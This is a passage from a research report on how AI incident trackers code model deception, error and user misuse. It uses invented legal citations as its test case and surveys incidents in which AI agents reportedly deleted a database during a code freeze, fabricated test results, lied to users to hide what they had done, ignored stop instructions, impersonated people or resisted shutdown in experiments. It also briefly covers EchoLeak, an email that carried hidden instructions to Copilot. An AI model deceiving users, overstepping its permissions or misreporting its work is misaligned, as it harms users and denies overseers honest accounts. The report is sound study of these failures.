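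Suppose a consultancy sells a government department a report with invented references and later refunds part of the fee. On the MIT scale, both the department's loss on a report it can't trust and the firm's refund could count as financial loss, even though the refund offsets part of the department's loss. If officials had already used the report to change a benefit or a rule, the worst harm might fall on members of the public, and the coverage a tracker depends on might not mention them.

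### Harmed workers

A database's fields also affect which harms a researcher can find. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for incidents involving workers.

Ledford searched the OECD's site for incidents from January 2023 to August 1, 2024, with "affected stakeholders" set to workers and the country set to the United States. The search returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

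The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the full text of their reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". The searches returned about 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harms or risks for people at work. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation".

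The OECD's 600 incidents and Ledford's set of 57 are not comparable counts of harm to workers. The OECD search covered one country and less than two years, while the other covered the entire database. Ledford excluded speculative harms from the 57, whereas the OECD monitor had marked 35 percent of its 600 incidents as future threats. The OECD's "workers" also included both people whose jobs AI affects and people who build AI systems. The filter makes incidents easy to find, but Ledford concluded that neither tracker recorded harm to workers in enough detail to support policy.

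The entries for the Utah and Chicago citation cases both list workers as affected stakeholders, but the only workers central to either case are lawyers and their staff. Someone filtering for people harmed by AI at work would therefore find lawyers in trouble over their own filings alongside warehouse staff or actors.

Anyone studying harm to lawyers' clients would have to work much as Ledford did. The OECD entries discussed here have no label for clients. The AI Incident Database lists them as harmed parties under many labels, including "Legal clients", "Clients of lawyers", "Clients of Morgan & Morgan" and "Unnamed clients represented by unnamed Norwegian lawyer", and also lists clients by name. A search for any one of these labels would miss most of the others.

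## Whether the codes can separate deception, error and misuse

Comparing real citation cases can't show why their codes differ, because the cases differ in too many ways. *Mata* and *Ko v. Li* had different lawyers, judges and press coverage, any of which could explain the difference in their codes. A hypothetical comparison avoids this problem by keeping the harm fixed and changing only the cause.

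Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot for research and files a brief that cites one invented decision. The other side's lawyers spend ten hours looking for it and bill their client. The judge then writes a short ruling that traces the citation to AI and leaves any penalty for later. (Judges punish dishonesty more heavily than carelessness, so if the comparison included the penalty, the harm would change along with the cause.) The events before the filing could have gone in five ways:

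- Plain invention: the chatbot makes up the case, and nothing in its information contradicts it. The lawyer believes it and doesn't check.
- False assurance: the same happens, except that the lawyer asks whether the case is real and the chatbot replies that it is.
- False match: the chatbot searches a legal database for the case, gets no results and reports a match.
- Ignored warning: the chatbot makes up the case as in the plain invention, but someone had warned the lawyer that chatbots do this. He still doesn't check.
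- Knowing filing: the chatbot makes up the case, the lawyer knows it is false, and he files it anyway.

This exercise assumes that the coder knows all of these facts, though real coders rarely know so much. The assumption makes the test fair to the schemes, because if two cases get the same code, gaps in newspaper coverage can't be the reason.

### The five cases coded

The codes below are this report's own, based on each scheme's definitions and existing entries. No tracker has coded these cases. Where the definitions allow two codes, the table gives both.

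| Scheme and field | Plain invention | False assurance | False match | Ignored warning | Knowing filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: main cause | AI | AI | AI | AI or human | Human |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional or intentional | Unintentional | Intentional |
| MIT: timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
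| MIT: subdomain | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 or 7.1 | 3.1 or 5.1 | 4.3 |
| CSET: direct link to the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSET: developed or deployed to do harm | No | No | No | No | No, or yes if the lawyer is the deployer |
| CSET: autonomy | Autonomy3 | Autonomy3 | Autonomy3 | Autonomy3 | Autonomy3 |
| OECD: label | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| OECD: harm types | Economic, public interest | Economic, public interest | Economic, public interest | Economic, public interest | Economic, public interest |
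| Charlotin: party using AI | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| Charlotin: nature of hallucination | Fabricated case law (1) | Fabricated case law (1) | Fabricated case law (1) | Fabricated case law (1) | Fabricated case law (1) |

Seven of the eleven fields have the same value for all five cases. The plain invention and the false assurance match in every field, so a researcher could not tell from the codes that a lawyer had asked the chatbot about the case and received a false answer.

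Only MIT's intent and subdomain codes might set the false match apart. Subdomain 3.1 covers systems that "inadvertently" produce false information, so a coder who thinks the chatbot misreported its search on purpose has reason to look for another code. Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 both mention deception, but 7.2 is about dangerous capabilities, and the AI Incident Database defines it in terms of "mass harm", which doesn't fit a single bad brief. A coder who thinks the chatbot misread an empty result would stay with 3.1 or choose 7.3, for lack of capability. MIT's codes can therefore record whether the model deceived or erred, but only after the coder has decided which it did.

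The case of the ignored warning is harder to pick out than the table makes it appear. Code 5.1 covers overreliance, but it fits the lawyer in the plain invention case almost as well, since he didn't check the AI's output either. No field in any of the four schemes records whether the user had a reason to be careful.

MIT's scheme best handles the case of a lawyer who knowingly files false AI output. The cause is human and the outcome intentional, and category 4.3 covers people who use AI to gain an advantage by cheating or fraud. These codes fit easily because the lawyer's intent is clear in this example. But Crabill's entry is coded "unintentional" despite his false claim about the intern.

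Free-text entries can distinguish deception, error and misuse better than the coded fields can. Charlotin's summaries often describe a lawyer's excuse, and the OECD's rationales could mention a warning, though their use of "misuse" and "malfunction" is too inconsistent to rely on. The University of Waterloo's scheme for AIAAIC incidents would separate people who ignored a warning (over-trusting) from people who knowingly filed false material (abuse). But it has a single code for hallucination and malfunction, which would cover the chatbot's part in all five cases.

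### What would count as deception

Whether the chatbot deceived the lawyer in the false assurance or the false match depends on the definition of deception. Some researchers require an intention to mislead. Others require only that the system contradicts what it believes, and others only that its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) take the first view in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They say a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person to believe something false that the system does not itself believe. They define belief and intention through behaviour, so one can apply the definition to a language model without settling whether it has a mind. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true. It intends an effect if the effect is a reason for its choice, so that a different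 choice would have served it just as well if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie whenever it conflicts with what the model believes. The researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true. They then give it a reason to say otherwise and check whether its statement contradicts its earlier answers. They found that leading models often lied under this pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

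*AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2024), also defines deception without claiming that AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. It defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system meets this definition if its behaviour regularly misleads people and makes sense as a way of achieving something.

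On the first two views, the false assurance is not deception. The comparison assumes that nothing in the chatbot's information contradicted the case, so when it confirmed the case it was repeating its mistake. On the third view, it might be deception if the chatbot regularly confirms cases it has made up because its training rewarded reassuring answers. One conversation can't show that, so a coder would need to know how the same model replies to many users who ask the same question.

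ChatGPT's claim in *Mata* that it had double-checked the case is easier to judge. Since no check had taken place, one could argue that the claim contradicted the model's information about its own actions, even if not its information about *Varghese*. But if the reply was only a likely continuation of the conversation, as Willison suggested, it may not have drawn on any record of those actions.

The false match is a better candidate for model deception on every view. The chatbot's report contradicts the empty search result in the text it is working from, which meets the definition of model deception used here. It also meets the belief test, provided that the chatbot took in the result. If the chatbot answers "none" when asked how many results the search returned, but still reports a match, it is hard to argue that it innocently misread the result.

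Even then, Ward's test might not be met. Suppose training had rewarded the chatbot for finishing searches successfully, and it would have reported a match whether or not anyone was going to believe it. The lawyer's false belief would then be a by-product of the report, not a reason for it. Many people would still call the report a lie, and I think they would be right, but the disagreement is about what "lie" means. If a database used the word without defining it, its statistics would reflect that disagreement.

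### Signals inside the model

Classing a made-up case as plain invention assumes that nothing in the model contradicts it, which may often be false. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they answered questions. The classifiers could often distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sometimes the internal activity pointed to the correct answer although the model kept giving a wrong one.

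A chatbot that invents a decision may hold some internal signal that the decision is doubtful. If any such signal counts as "its own information", many ordinary hallucinations become deception, and the distinction is of little use. It seems better to count the signal only if the model can use it, for example by expressing doubt when someone asks neutrally. The false match would still be deception under that reading, because the model can report that its search found nothing.

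Researchers also dispute whether these classifiers detect belief at all. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two earlier methods and found that they failed in basic ways, for instance on sentences with a "not" added. A classifier may have learned a feature that usually accompanies truth in its training examples, such as how common a statement is. This is a serious problem for invented cases, because a model can register a case's name as unusual without representing the case as unreal.

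### Entries in which a system reportedly lied

None of the ten citation entries compared earlier has a code that suggests deception, but citation cases may be the wrong place to look for it. The clearest accusations of deception concern AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code instead of only answering questions.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the old version, which delayed the recovery.

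Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reported that the agent apparently tried to cover up what it had done and even "lied". In three of the five headlines attached to the database entry, journalists accuse the agent of lying or telling "fibs". The database, however, codes AI as the main cause, the intent as "unintentional" and the risk as 7.3, lack of capability or robustness.

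This entry has the same cause and intent codes as *Mata* and the same risk code as *Ko v. Li*. A researcher who looked only at the codes would have no reason to suspect that it differs in kind from a lawyer's false citations, or that anyone had accused a machine of hiding what it had done.

The code "unintentional" is defensible if it refers to the deletion, which nobody wanted and which may have been a blunder. It seems harder to defend for the fake data and the claim about recovery, which came later. The entry has one intent code for the deletion and the later acts, just as the Schwartz entry has one for his March filing and April affidavit.

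The false statements also differ from one another. The claim that recovery was impossible could have been an ordinary false output if the agent had no information about the backups. In that case, any delay that resulted from Lemkin's belief in the claim was human-mediated harm, much like the harm from a lawyer's reliance on an invented case. The fabricated test results are closer to the false match, because an agent that runs tests normally receives their results. Saying more would require seeing what the agent had received before it wrote the results.

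The agent's own confession doesn't show whether it deceived its user or made an error. A headline quotes it as admitting to "a catastrophic error in judgment", but a model can generate a plausible confession in the same way as it generates a plausible excuse. According to Common Dreams, another coding agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and made up data to support the claim. When its user challenged it, it replied, "I didn't think of it as lying when I did it", and said it had wanted him to stop being angry. That may have been its motive, or it may equally be the sort of thing people write when accused of lying.

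The OECD's summary in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) goes further than the AI Incident Database's description by saying that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". The entry's rationale attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", but the summary describes no misuse by Lemkin, who had told the agent not to change the code. The harm types are economic and reputational. Outside the summary, only a general reference to transparency among the OECD principles might hint at the cover-up.

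In April 2026, in a similar case with no alleged lie, a coding agent wiped the database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion as a mistake that resulted from misinterpreting a routine task. The OECD's monitor labels both deletions as incidents, so readers can't tell the alleged cover-up from the mistake by the label, though they can by comparing the two summaries.

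### Deception in the text but not in the fields

*AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, March 2026) shows most clearly the gap between an entry's text and its coded fields. The entry lists 15 articles about a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents that ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. Thirteen of the 15 rationales mention deception in some form, but the entry's only harm type is economic or property harm, and its listed principles are robustness and safety.

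The explanations are as inconsistent here as in the citation cases. One rationale gives "misuse or malfunction" as the cause, though the study was about systems that disobeyed their users. Another describes a malfunction in which the systems "deliberately disobey user instructions", but it is hard to see how a malfunction could be deliberate in any ordinary sense. The monitor labels 14 of the articles incidents and the remaining one a hazard, on the ground that no direct harm had been reported, although the study had documented deleted emails and files. All 700 or so cases share this one entry, so a count of incidents would include them only once.

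The OECD classifies laboratory findings of deception as hazards rather than incidents. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found models hiding their goals in safety tests, the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) treated this as a "plausible future risk". The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) likewise classifies experiments with shutdown commands and threats as a hazard, because no harm had yet occurred. This follows from the OECD's definitions, but it puts some of the best evidence of deception under "hazard", since experimenters can control what a model is told and see what it does with that information, while the incidents mostly rest on users' accounts.

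Some newer entries in the AI Incident Database describe deception outright. *Incident 1633* concerns cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet from July 26, 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, many "allegedly involving deceptive attempts" to get real developers to accept malicious code. The entry has no cause codes.

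Two others appear in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* list. In one, an Anthropic agent reportedly sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about a homicide. In the other, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs impersonated staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Impersonation is hard to describe as an ordinary error, but the fabricated tip could be a lie or a hallucination that the agent passed on. If it was a hallucination, the agent acted on false output, as a lawyer does in a citation case, and no person was involved until the police received the tip.

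### How often the database uses the deception codes

Code 7.1 is the closest to a code for model deception. At most eight incidents in the AI Incident Database can have this code, and the Replit incident is not one of them.

Incidents coded as "intentional" with "AI" as the main cause are much more common. The AI Incident Database has 416 incidents coded as intentional, but only 289 coded with a human or "other" main cause. Even if all 289 were intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents would have AI as their main cause.

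The intent in these 127 incidents may be that of a person who programmed or used the AI, so they shouldn't be read as 127 cases of deceptive models. Of all the coded incidents, 283 belong to the domain of malicious actors and misuse. In a scam with a cloned voice, a coder could name the AI as the cause because the cloned voice persuaded the victim, and choose "intentional" because the scammer wanted the money. Many of the 127 are probably incidents of this sort, though the published totals don't show how many.

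An incident can be coded as unintentional even when the model seems to act with hostile purpose. The AI Incident Database entry on Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users was coded "AI" and "unintentional", with exposure to toxic content as the risk. The coding may well be right, since Microsoft did not want the threats and threatening text doesn't prove that the chatbot had a plan. This entry and the one on Replit suggest that a search for "AI, intentional" would return entries about fraudsters and miss the systems that reporters accuse of lying, though two entries are too few to establish a rule.

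### A tracker that scores deception

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a field for deception in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list covers 44 events in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and METR scores each on two scales. "Overreach" is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had asked for. "Deception" covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to users or erasing evidence (METR, 2026).

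METR collected 44 incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen of them came from METR's own evaluations. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs.

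METR's scales would separate some of the five citation cases. The false match would count as lying to a user if the chatbot knew the search had found nothing. The plain invention would be left out of the collection, which only includes cases where the agent deliberately acted against the user's intention. METR therefore makes its main judgment, whether the agent acted deliberately, when it decides which cases to include, before it scores them.

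METR's score measures how hard a deception was to detect, not how sure METR was that it was deception. METR sorts deception into four tiers by how much oversight someone would have needed to catch it, and a Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard they would have been to discover. If a chatbot invented a case that anyone could look up, the incident would score low even if the chatbot had plainly lied about it.

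### Misalignment, accident and misuse

Writers on AI risk often sort harms into three classes. In misalignment, a system pursues a goal that its designers or users don't want. In an accident, it fails without pursuing such a goal. In misuse, a person deliberately uses it to do harm. The next table lists the best-fitting class for each citation case, then all the contributing factors.

| Case | Best single class | Contributing causes |
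|---|---|---|
| Plain invention | Accident | The chatbot's error; the lawyer's failure to check |
| False assurance | Accident, or misalignment if training rewarded reassurance | The original error; the false confirmation; the lawyer's reliance on the chatbot to check itself |
| False match | Misalignment, unless the chatbot misread the result | The false report of the search; the lawyer's failure to check |
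| Ignored warning | Accident | The chatbot's error; the lawyer's disregard of a warning |
| Knowing filing | Misuse | The chatbot's error; the lawyer's dishonesty |

Choosing one class per event is useful because the shares then add up to 100 percent, and readers can compare them from year to year. The classes also call for different responses: better research tools for an accident, changes in training for misalignment, and professional discipline for a lawyer who cites a case he knows is false. If coders could choose every class that applied, they might choose the same two for nearly every citation case, and the field would no longer help readers distinguish between those cases.

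But small changes in definition move these boundaries. If "misuse" includes carelessness, the ignored warning moves from accident to misuse, and perhaps the plain invention does too. If "misalignment" includes any behaviour that training rewarded and users don't want, then a chatbot trained to give confident answers is misaligned whenever it invents a case instead of admitting that it found none. The plain invention could therefore be classed as an accident, misuse or misalignment.

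A single class also treats the chatbot's conduct and the lawyer's as alternatives, although they can vary independently. A chatbot could report a false match to a lawyer who already knew the case was invented and wanted a printout to show the judge. That event would involve both a deceptive model and a dishonest user, and a coder who could assign only one class would have to leave one of them out.

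An interviewee in Scientific American argues that people are responsible for what agents do, because people create them and give them their tasks. Coders can accept this and still record that a model misreported a search. A lawyer is responsible for an invented citation in his brief whether the chatbot lied or erred, so coders can list him as responsible without listing him as the only cause.

On balance, the case for recording several causes is stronger, mainly because a published rule can reduce a list of contributing causes to one class per event, but nobody can recover the other causes from that class alone. Hoffmann's six mechanisms already allow several labels for one incident, and the GMF taxonomy marks each label as known or potential. A list that combined these features would limit the box-ticking, because coders would have to justify every cause and say which ones were guesses.

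### Public facts and diagnoses

An editor could object that separating deception, error and misuse is too much to ask of a database. Its entries describe allegations taken from news reports and court papers, and its staff cannot inspect commercial models. If it had a code for deception, coders would apply it based on headlines like the ones about Replit. On this view, the database should record who filed what and what happened next, and leave it to others to work out what lawyers were thinking and what happened inside the models.

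Coding the "main cause" of an incident requires a diagnosis. To code *Mata* as "AI" and *Ko v. Li* as "human", a person or program has to judge that the chatbot mattered more than the lawyer in the first case and less in the second. The code "unintentional" is also a diagnosis. When applied to a chatbot, it rules out intent, even though the reports may contain no evidence about intent.

MIT's definitions refer to how the sources "present" the cause, so the codes could be defended as descriptions of the coverage, not the event. The Replit incident is difficult to reconcile with that defence, because several sources present the agent as lying to hide what it had done, yet the intent code is "unintentional". Either the code refers only to the deletion, or the language model that assigned it discounted what the reporters had written. Discounting a sensational headline would be sensible, but the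 code would then reflect the model's own judgement about the cause.

Editors who want to avoid diagnosing the cause could leave that field blank, or enter "unknown" when no passage in the sources supports a value. They could also record more observable facts, such as whether a user asked the chatbot to confirm a case, what it replied, whether a search returned anything, and whether someone had warned the user. A court or a reporter can establish these facts without a theory of how the model works. A yes-or-no field for whether the system confirmed a false output when asked would separate false assurance from plain invention, which none of the eleven fields in the comparison can do.

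## What evidence would separate the cases, and who collects it

An editor would need to see the conversation to record whether a chatbot confirmed an invented case when the lawyer asked about it. To tell a false match from a plain invention, the editor would also need the search results that the chatbot received. Only evidence about the lawyer can show whether he was careless or dishonest. Judging by the citation cases discussed so far, each of the usual sources has part of this evidence.

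| Evidence | What it could settle | News reports | Court rulings | Company logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Whether the user asked for confirmation, and what the chatbot replied | A few quoted lines or a screenshot | Sometimes, if the filer produces it | Usually, until the company deletes it |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test | The product's name at best | The product's name, and often not even that | Yes |
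| Search results the model received | Whether the chatbot contradicted what it had in front of it | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the company logs its tools |
| Repeated runs | Whether the error was a one-off or a habit | An occasional test by a journalist | No | No, but the company could run them |
| Warnings shown | Whether the user had a reason to be careful | Sometimes | Sometimes, from testimony | Perhaps |
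| What the user checked and knew | Whether the user was careless or dishonest | The user's own account | Often | Only hints in the prompts |

The best evidence about the model is in the company's chat logs, but court rulings are the best source on what the user did. A log might show that a lawyer never asked the model whether a case existed, but not whether he looked it up elsewhere. A judge can question him about that under oath, but seldom has a reason to find out which version of the model he used. The company also can't tell from its log whether the lawyer filed the invented case or discarded it, so someone has to match the log to the court filing.

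To get this evidence, a tester would have to question the same chatbot repeatedly, for example about 100 invented cases. If it confirmed 95 of them as real, that would suggest that it regularly reassures users, whereas five confirmations would look more like occasional slips. A regular pattern would not prove deception, but it would matter for definitions that require one. The tester needs the same model version and settings as in the original incident, including "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Willison may not have tested the version that Schwartz used.

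### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD monitor takes its entries from news articles, but in 2025 the OECD also published a framework for people who report incidents directly. The framework has 29 criteria, which the OECD chose from 88 in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and its own monitor. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type.

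The third criterion, on the system's relation to the incident, comes closest to a cause code. A reporter can choose several of these options and explain each one:

- the system was the main reason for the incident, for example because its output was wrong
- the system played a secondary part
- the system missed a problem that it should have caught
- "overreliance and intentional misuse"
- human error by a developer, an operator or a user
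- the system worked as intended but broke the law
- some other link, which the reporter describes

A reporter can record both a chatbot's error and a lawyer's reliance on it. The OECD's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool, which is much like a lawyer accepting an invented case.

But the fourth option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", groups careless users with dishonest ones. It would cover both a lawyer who trusted an invented case and one who knew the case was invented. An annex defines the two terms separately, but its definition of overreliance includes a user who "intentionally misuses the AI or overly depends on it". The human error option overlaps with both, since it covers mistakes users make because they misunderstand an output. It would also cover Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine.

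The form therefore covers user conduct, in the third criterion and in an optional one on "unintended/wrongful" use. Other optional criteria cover whether the incident was linked to the training data, the model or the interaction of several systems. None of them covers whether the system misled anyone or contradicted its own information. Reporters would choose the same options for a false match and a plain invention, and could record the difference only in the free text.

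The system's version and the steps to reproduce the incident are also optional. Reporters must provide supporting material. They could upload the whole conversation, but a link to a news story would presumably be enough. The OECD acknowledges that further guidelines may help to get information about causes from people with privileged access.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes a form that requires the model's version and separates observations from diagnoses. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and later selects suspected contributing factors, which include "model issue", "user behaviour" and "unknown". This separation would stop a reporter's theory about the cause from replacing the facts, but "user behaviour" still covers both kinds of lawyer, and "model issue" could mean an error or a lie.

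### Logs that developers could keep

Research on AI agents offers more detailed proposals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts investigation methods from fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools) and cognitive errors, which are an agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The paper uses "cognitive" to describe behaviour and doesn't assume that agents have humanlike minds. It also lists the records an investigator would need to test each explanation.

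| Type of record | What the incident report should contain | What the developer should keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log | All inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | The exact version, and settings such as temperature | Training methods, test results and a log of changes to each version |
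| Tools | Which tools the agent could use, and for what | What the agent asked of each tool, what came back and any errors |

The tool records would help most with the false match, because they would show that the legal database had returned nothing. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, might show whether the chatbot had noticed. Under this scheme, overlooking the empty result would be a failure of observation, and misreading it would be a failure of understanding. If the chatbot noticed the result and reported a match anyway, that would be a failure of decision-making, perhaps because it put finishing the task ahead of reporting accurately. The scheme has no category for deception, but these records would give a coder grounds for choosing among these three failures. They wouldn't be conclusive, because a chain of thought does not always reflect how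 the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how much public accounts of incidents leave out. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as the user's own, or identified them as coming from someone else and followed them anyway.

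Change logs could help explain why a chatbot gave a false assurance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. The company had trouble finding the reason, but suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. If a chatbot began confirming invented cases more often after such an update, an investigator would have some reason to suspect the training.

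The scheme covers users less thoroughly. Its listed factors include unclear instructions and conflicting tasks, but not a person accepting the agent's work without checking it. An investigator would need another source for evidence of that, such as a court's findings.

AI companies may also delete logs before anyone investigates. In 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to normally store nothing. In *Mata*, Judge Castel's order of May 4 came 64 days after the first false filing, and in *Coomer* the judge questioned the lawyers after 55 days. In both cases, a 30-day log would already have been deleted unless someone had asked the company to keep it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default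 period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store logs longer for riskier uses.

### Mandatory reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

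The word "indirectly" allows the definition to include harm that results from a person's decision. If a doctor relies on a system's wrong reading of a scan and a patient dies, the doctor's part in the death does not by itself exclude the event. Most false citations would be excluded for other reasons. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses for research is probably not a high-risk system, and ten hours of an opponent's legal fees are very unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

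The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply these rules, which ended on November 7, 2025. Latham & Watkins, the law firm from *Concord v. Anthropic*, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, the Act's wording is a firmer basis than the draft for deciding whether harm through a person's decision counts as a serious incident.

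According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission first asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The first question is awkward when the main problem was the user. The Commission's questions about who was affected focus mostly on users, but many of the people harmed by false citations are clients and opponents who never used the chatbot.

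A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was more demanding. Developers who signed it would have to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and describe the outputs that contributed. For a false citation, the report would include the chatbot's replies and probably the filing.

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against them to subvert their controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot that lied to a lawyer about a search would not qualify, because it would have deceived a user, not its developer.

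### Transcripts from public posts

Researchers can also collect conversations that users publish themselves, as Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did in *Scheming in the wild* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. This is the study whose nearly 700 cases the OECD monitor put into a single entry. Mylius also built the tool behind the MIT tracker. The researchers looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want.

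They worked in four steps, using posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026:

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with scheming or a strong reaction, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence out of nine. It gave 895 posts a score of five or more.
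4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents.

Some of these incidents closely resemble the citation cases. In one, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved a user's files to disk, and confirmed it both times the user asked. It had kept the contents only in its temporary working text, and the data was lost. This is at least a false assurance. An activity log could show whether the agent had ever tried to save the files, and so whether its claim contradicted its own record.

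Another post has better evidence of deception. Google's Gemini mentioned a user's past experience with a software tool, and the user asked how it knew. Its chain of thought reportedly included a plan to conceal that the information came from stored personal data, and it then claimed to have made a logical inference. If the screenshot is genuine and complete, that claim contradicted the information the model had. The main evidence of deception is in the chain of thought, which a newspaper summary would probably have left out.

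Besides deceptions, the 698 incidents include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction to stop. Of the 698, 516 (74 percent) received the minimum score of five, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility.

The scoring model had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. To test it, the researchers had two experts rate 52 posts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. This is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to detect a rare but important mistake. If the model wrongly passed one in every 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, it would add about 183 false reports to a total of 895.

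Shaffer Shane and colleagues also acknowledge that people can fake screenshots or misdescribe the context. Links to shared conversations are harder to fake and usually show more of the exchange, but they don't cover many of the agents that work outside a chat window. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose by only about 70 percent. That could mean systems were misbehaving more, more people were using agents, or users had become better at documenting what happened.

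This method provides some of the evidence about the model that news-based trackers lack. It is much less useful for studying cases involving careless lawyers, who have little reason to post the conversations that got them into trouble.

### Privacy, effort and control of the logs

A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and some of those prompts may be legally privileged. Removing names does not always protect sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered it from anonymised data. For a false citation, though, an editor mainly needs the request for cases, any question about whether those cases exist, the replies and the search results. A lawyer could usually disclose these without revealing the client's account of the facts, though a request for supporting cases may still reveal a legal strategy.

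Detailed reports also take time to write and to read. One person's 500-dollar fine would hardly justify investigating a model's training. But a chatbot's tendency to confirm invented cases might only show up across hundreds of small incidents, so ignoring all of them would also be a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to collect a few facts every time, such as the date, the product, the version and the false passage, and to request full logs for serious cases and a sample of the rest. Ezell and colleagues mention that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the log. A tracker could store that identifier without publishing the conversation.

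People are also less likely to report what they knew if they could lose their licence for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity as one of the main design choices. Anonymity could encourage lawyers to report invented cases they caught before filing. It would help less after a filing, when the lawyer's name is already in the court record.

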